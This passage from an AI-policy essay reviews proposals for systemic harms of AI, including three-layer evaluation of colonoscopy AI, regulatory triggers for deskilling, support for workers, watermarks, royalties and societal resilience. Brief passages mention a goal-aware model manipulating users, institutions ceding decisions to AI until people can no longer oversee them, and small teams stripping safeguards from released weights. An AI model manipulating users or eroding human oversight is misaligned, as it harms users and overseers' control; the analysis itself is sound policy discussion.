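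A broader agenda would change every stage of training. Besides removing toxic material from the training text, developers would add more examples of wise and considerate behaviour. They would reward traits such as honesty separately instead of combining everything into one score. They would also give the model a memory of each person's long-term goals. Suppose a student tells an assistant in September that she wants to learn to write well, then asks it for a finished essay in November. A model trained to satisfy immediate requests would write the essay, while a positively aligned model might remind her of her goal and offer to discuss an outline.

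This approach could be called paternalistic, an objection Laukkonen and colleagues take seriously. They reply that users should choose the goals and be free to pick a model that simply follows instructions instead. That helps, but most people never change a default setting, so the company would still decide for many of them. A model that knows people's deepest ambitions and steers them accordingly could also manipulate them very effectively. There is little evidence yet that the approach works, since benchmarks for it are only starting to appear. It would also mainly help users, rather than the people whose work the model replaces.

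### Evaluators: three layers of testing

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing AI in three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. AI systems that mark suspicious growths during colonoscopies show what each layer would add.

Evaluators would first test the system alone, running it on recorded procedures from many hospitals and counting the growths it found, the ones it missed and its false alarms. Such tests can mislead even about accuracy. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This layer of evaluation also would not measure deskilling, however accurate the colonoscopy system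 was.

The second layer would test doctors. Evaluators could randomly assign half of a group of doctors to start using the system now and the rest to start a year later and, every few months, test all of them without it. Because both groups would gain a year's experience, comparing them would separate the effect of AI from that of practice, which the Polish and Norwegian studies could not do.

Such a trial could harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose by nearly eight percentage points once they had AI. If AI caused that rise, then in about eight of every 100 patients, a doctor working without AI would miss a growth they would have found with it. Evaluators could use recorded procedures instead, but that wouldn't test how well a doctor moves the camera.

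For the third layer, evaluators would compare regions that adopted the system at different times. They would measure cancers diagnosed between screenings, trainees' unaided performance, what happened on days when the system failed, and how many hospitals depended on the same supplier. This would take years and require national health records, so no developer could do it before release. Hospitals might have replaced the system by the time the results arrived, but the findings could still be useful because doctors may come to rely on the new system in much the same way.

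### A trigger for a slow harm

Evidence from the third layer would achieve little if nobody had to act on it. An ordinary capability threshold can't catch deskilling, but a government could set a trigger based on the harm itself, and make the consequence a review rather than a ban. Here is an invented example:

| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of colonoscopies without AI in which the doctor finds a precancerous growth |
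| Baseline | Average at the same hospitals in the two years before they introduced AI |
| Level that prompts a review | A fall of three percentage points in two half-yearly readings in a row |
| Body that must respond | The medical regulator, which has 90 days to order a remedy or explain publicly why it won't |

The regulator might require regular sessions without AI, or ask the developer to show the system's marks only after the doctor has had time to look.

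The trigger could fail for lack of data. If the baseline were 28%, the regulator would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.28 \times 0.72 + 0.25 \times 0.75\bigr)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}400$$

A single hospital that used AI for most patients would have too few unaided procedures to measure its dependence on AI. If every hospital used AI for every patient, there would be no unaided procedures to measure, just when dependence was greatest. The regulator would have to keep some procedures unaided, even though those patients would lose the benefits of AI.

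False alarms are another danger. A government that watched 20 unrelated indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at each reading. Requiring two bad readings in a row cuts this to about 5%, but delays the response to a real problem by six months. The indicator could also move for reasons unrelated to skill. If a country began screening younger people, doctors would find fewer growths because younger people have fewer. Doctors might also concentrate harder in sessions they knew would count toward the indicator.

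A similar trigger for junior hiring would be less reliable, because a rise in interest rates could set it off. It might still be worth having, since a labour ministry would then have to investigate the cause instead of waiting for economists to agree on it.

### Governments: help for workers

Hazra and colleagues make six recommendations. Two of them, support for people who lose their jobs and a stronger role for workers in making AI policy, follow directly from their argument about work. The other four concern open AI, detecting AI-written text, watermarking and paying for training data, and each needs its own justification.

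For displaced workers, they recommend better unemployment insurance, a wider safety net and retraining. Later evidence suggests a different emphasis, because firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed staff. A graduate who has never had a job often can't claim insurance that depends on past earnings, and neither can many freelancers. A scheme designed for laid-off employees would therefore miss the people with the clearest losses so far.

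Paying firms to take on trainees would fit the problem better, but some of the money would go to firms that would have hired them anyway. Suppose a government pays £5,000 for each of 100,000 trainees, and firms would have hired 80,000 of them without the subsidy. The scheme costs £500 million and creates 20,000 extra posts, so each extra post costs £25,000. That could still be worthwhile if a shortage of experienced staff would cost more later. Britain has so far relied mainly on research, AI training and apprenticeships.

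Hazra and colleagues want unions to give workers a voice. They cite the Writers Guild of America, which has negotiated contract terms on AI for scriptwriters, and a campaign to organise technology and video game workers. Unions know a lot about how firms use AI, but they mainly bargain for people who already have jobs. An agreement that protected current staff from dismissal could encourage an employer to save money by hiring fewer juniors. Hazra and colleagues also recommend that AI makers lobby for workers' interests, which fits awkwardly with their warning that AI companies already have too much influence over policy.

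### Governments: open models, watermarks and royalties

Hazra and colleagues want researchers to work on open models, whose training data and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public, because they think workers are more likely to benefit if a few giant companies don't control the technology. But a free model can replace a translator at least as easily as an expensive one. Openness also conflicts with some of their other aims. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer may be able to switch off its watermark, and publishing the training data could mean distributing books without their authors' consent.

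Governments have gone furthest on labelling AI content. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White) notes that the EU's AI Act requires clear disclosure of realistic AI-generated content, and that California requires watermarks that people can detect with free tools. California's law covers images, video and sound but not text, so it won't help a teacher who suspects that a pupil used AI to write an essay.

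Labelling genuine content may be more useful than labelling fakes. A watermark on AI-generated content protects people only if the fraudster's model adds one. Weyl and colleagues describe an industry standard that attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, with a record of who made the file and how it has changed. If banks signed all their messages this way, customers could check a letter without knowing which AI model a fraudster might have used.

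Hazra and colleagues say schools and conferences would also need to detect AI text. They accept that detectors make mistakes but argue that mammograms do too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 99 essays, nine of them by honest pupils. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious mammogram shows cancer, but there is no equivalent test for an essay. A school could use a flag as a reason to talk to the pupil about the work, but not as proof of cheating.

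For royalties, Hazra and colleagues point to a method based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing joint earnings by how much each contributor adds. Imagine a model that would earn 60 if a company trained it only on a newspaper archive, 30 if only on novels and 80 on both. The method considers both orders in which the company could add the two sources and averages what each one contributes:

$$\text{news} = \frac{60 + (80-30)}{2} = 55 \qquad\qquad \text{novels} = \frac{30 + (80-60)}{2} = 25$$

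Nobody could train a model on every possible combination of millions of authors' work. Weyl and colleagues argue that AI companies already have what they need to set prices, because they decide how much weight to give each source and measure how much a model improves with more data. An organisation like those that collect music royalties could then distribute the money.

These measurements suit large collections better than individual books. A model would hardly change if one novel were removed from its training data, so a single author's share could be close to zero. Even a fund of $1 billion a year would give 10 million creators only $100 each. Royalties may be fair payment for the use of someone's work, but they wouldn't replace an illustrator's lost commissions.

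Governments and courts have partly addressed the use of other people's work to train AI. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, but this was a single payment for past copying and gave authors no royalty on revenue from its models.

### Society: adapting to AI that already exists

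Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI that people already have, from efforts to change what AI can do or who can use it. They expect those efforts to become less effective as advanced models get cheaper to build and more developers release them without safeguards.

Adaptation can take place at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence stops that use from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For example, police could prosecute people who send fraudulent bank letters, email companies could improve their filters, and banks could refund victims.

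Bernardi and colleagues include one case close to systemic harm, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee those decisions. Governments could restrict automation in critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. They could also require human oversight, protect whistleblowers and remove AI decision-makers that do harm, much as competition authorities intervene against companies.

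The framework is harder to apply when a harmful use of AI is also beneficial. Society doesn't want to stop law firms from drafting contracts with AI, for example. Adaptation in this case would mean changing how people learn the profession, perhaps by requiring trainees to draft some contracts themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. Resilience is a society's capacity to keep doing this. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But road deaths were visible to everyone, and nobody keeps a count of lost skills. Adaptation can also be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking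 after its dangers were well understood.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" among defences against AI risks. They regard AI as transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it affects society. They want alignment to be one defence among many, and announced a non-profit, STABL, to study AI's progress and the obstacles that slow its effects. As its founders, they have an interest in calling resilience neglected. A breakdown of spending across these defences would test the claim. For climate policy, the OECD already estimates that 27% of finance goes to adaptation.

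If those who expect AI to change society gradually are right, there is some time to prepare. Weyl and colleagues are more worried that AI is developing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and they call for large investments in redesigning them. They also warn that new institutions can cause systemic harm. India's digital identity and payment systems brought hundreds of millions of people into the banking system, but authentication failures denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest.

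Safety researchers have begun to take resilience more seriously. In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They made societal resilience one of four main areas, along with risk assessment, safer development and control. Their report has six pages on resilience and four on control.

Most of those six pages, though, are about tracking AI models, agents and AI-made content, or preparing for attacks and other incidents. The participants also summarised their priorities for policymakers under seven headings, which include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. None is about jobs, skills or education, and the heading on AI agents in the economy covers the agents' reliability and security. Under the heading closest to systemic harm, mental health and consumer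 protection, the participants recommend real-world trials with a gradual release. Elsewhere they call research on AI's social effects greatly underemphasised and mention labour, inequality and education as subjects for it. They excluded policy research from the start, which explains why support for workers is missing, but it is harder to explain why deskilling is not a priority.

### Which proposals are worth the money?

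The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has tested most of the proposals on a large scale.

| Proposal | Cost | Evidence that it would help | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints instead of answers | Low, apart from lost revenue | Good for pupils in the short term | Small |
| Time limits on use | Low, apart from lost revenue | Weak | Small |
| User trials and usage data | Low | Good for finding harms, but they don't fix them | Some, if the data also reveal misuse |
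| Positive alignment | Moderate | Very little so far | Unclear |
| Three-layer tests with a trigger | Moderate | Sound methods, but an untested combination | Some, in critical services |
| Support for workers and trainees | High | Depends heavily on the design | Small and indirect |
| Open data and weights | Low for governments | Weak for protecting jobs | Could increase it |
| Watermarks and signatures | Low to moderate | Better for signatures than watermarks | Small |
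| Royalties | High for AI companies | Better for fairness than for jobs | None |
| Societal resilience | Varies widely | Good from road safety, limited for AI | Reduces it |

User trials and usage data are the best place to start because they cost little and would show which of the more expensive measures were worth paying for. Support for trainees is harder to justify on present evidence, but delaying it could also do harm, because a profession can't quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

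Releasing a model's weights openly is the clearest case where a remedy for concentrated economic power could make catastrophe more likely. Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Governments could support competition in other ways, such as enforcing competition law or giving smaller firms access to computing power.

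Critical infrastructure offers the best chance to reduce both systemic harms and catastrophic risk. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If a power company's engineers regularly practised running the grid without AI, they would keep their skills and could also restore electricity after a cyberattack or a failure of the AI system. Someone who cared only about catastrophe would still have good reason to fund that practice, but not to fund similar practice for trainees at a law firm.
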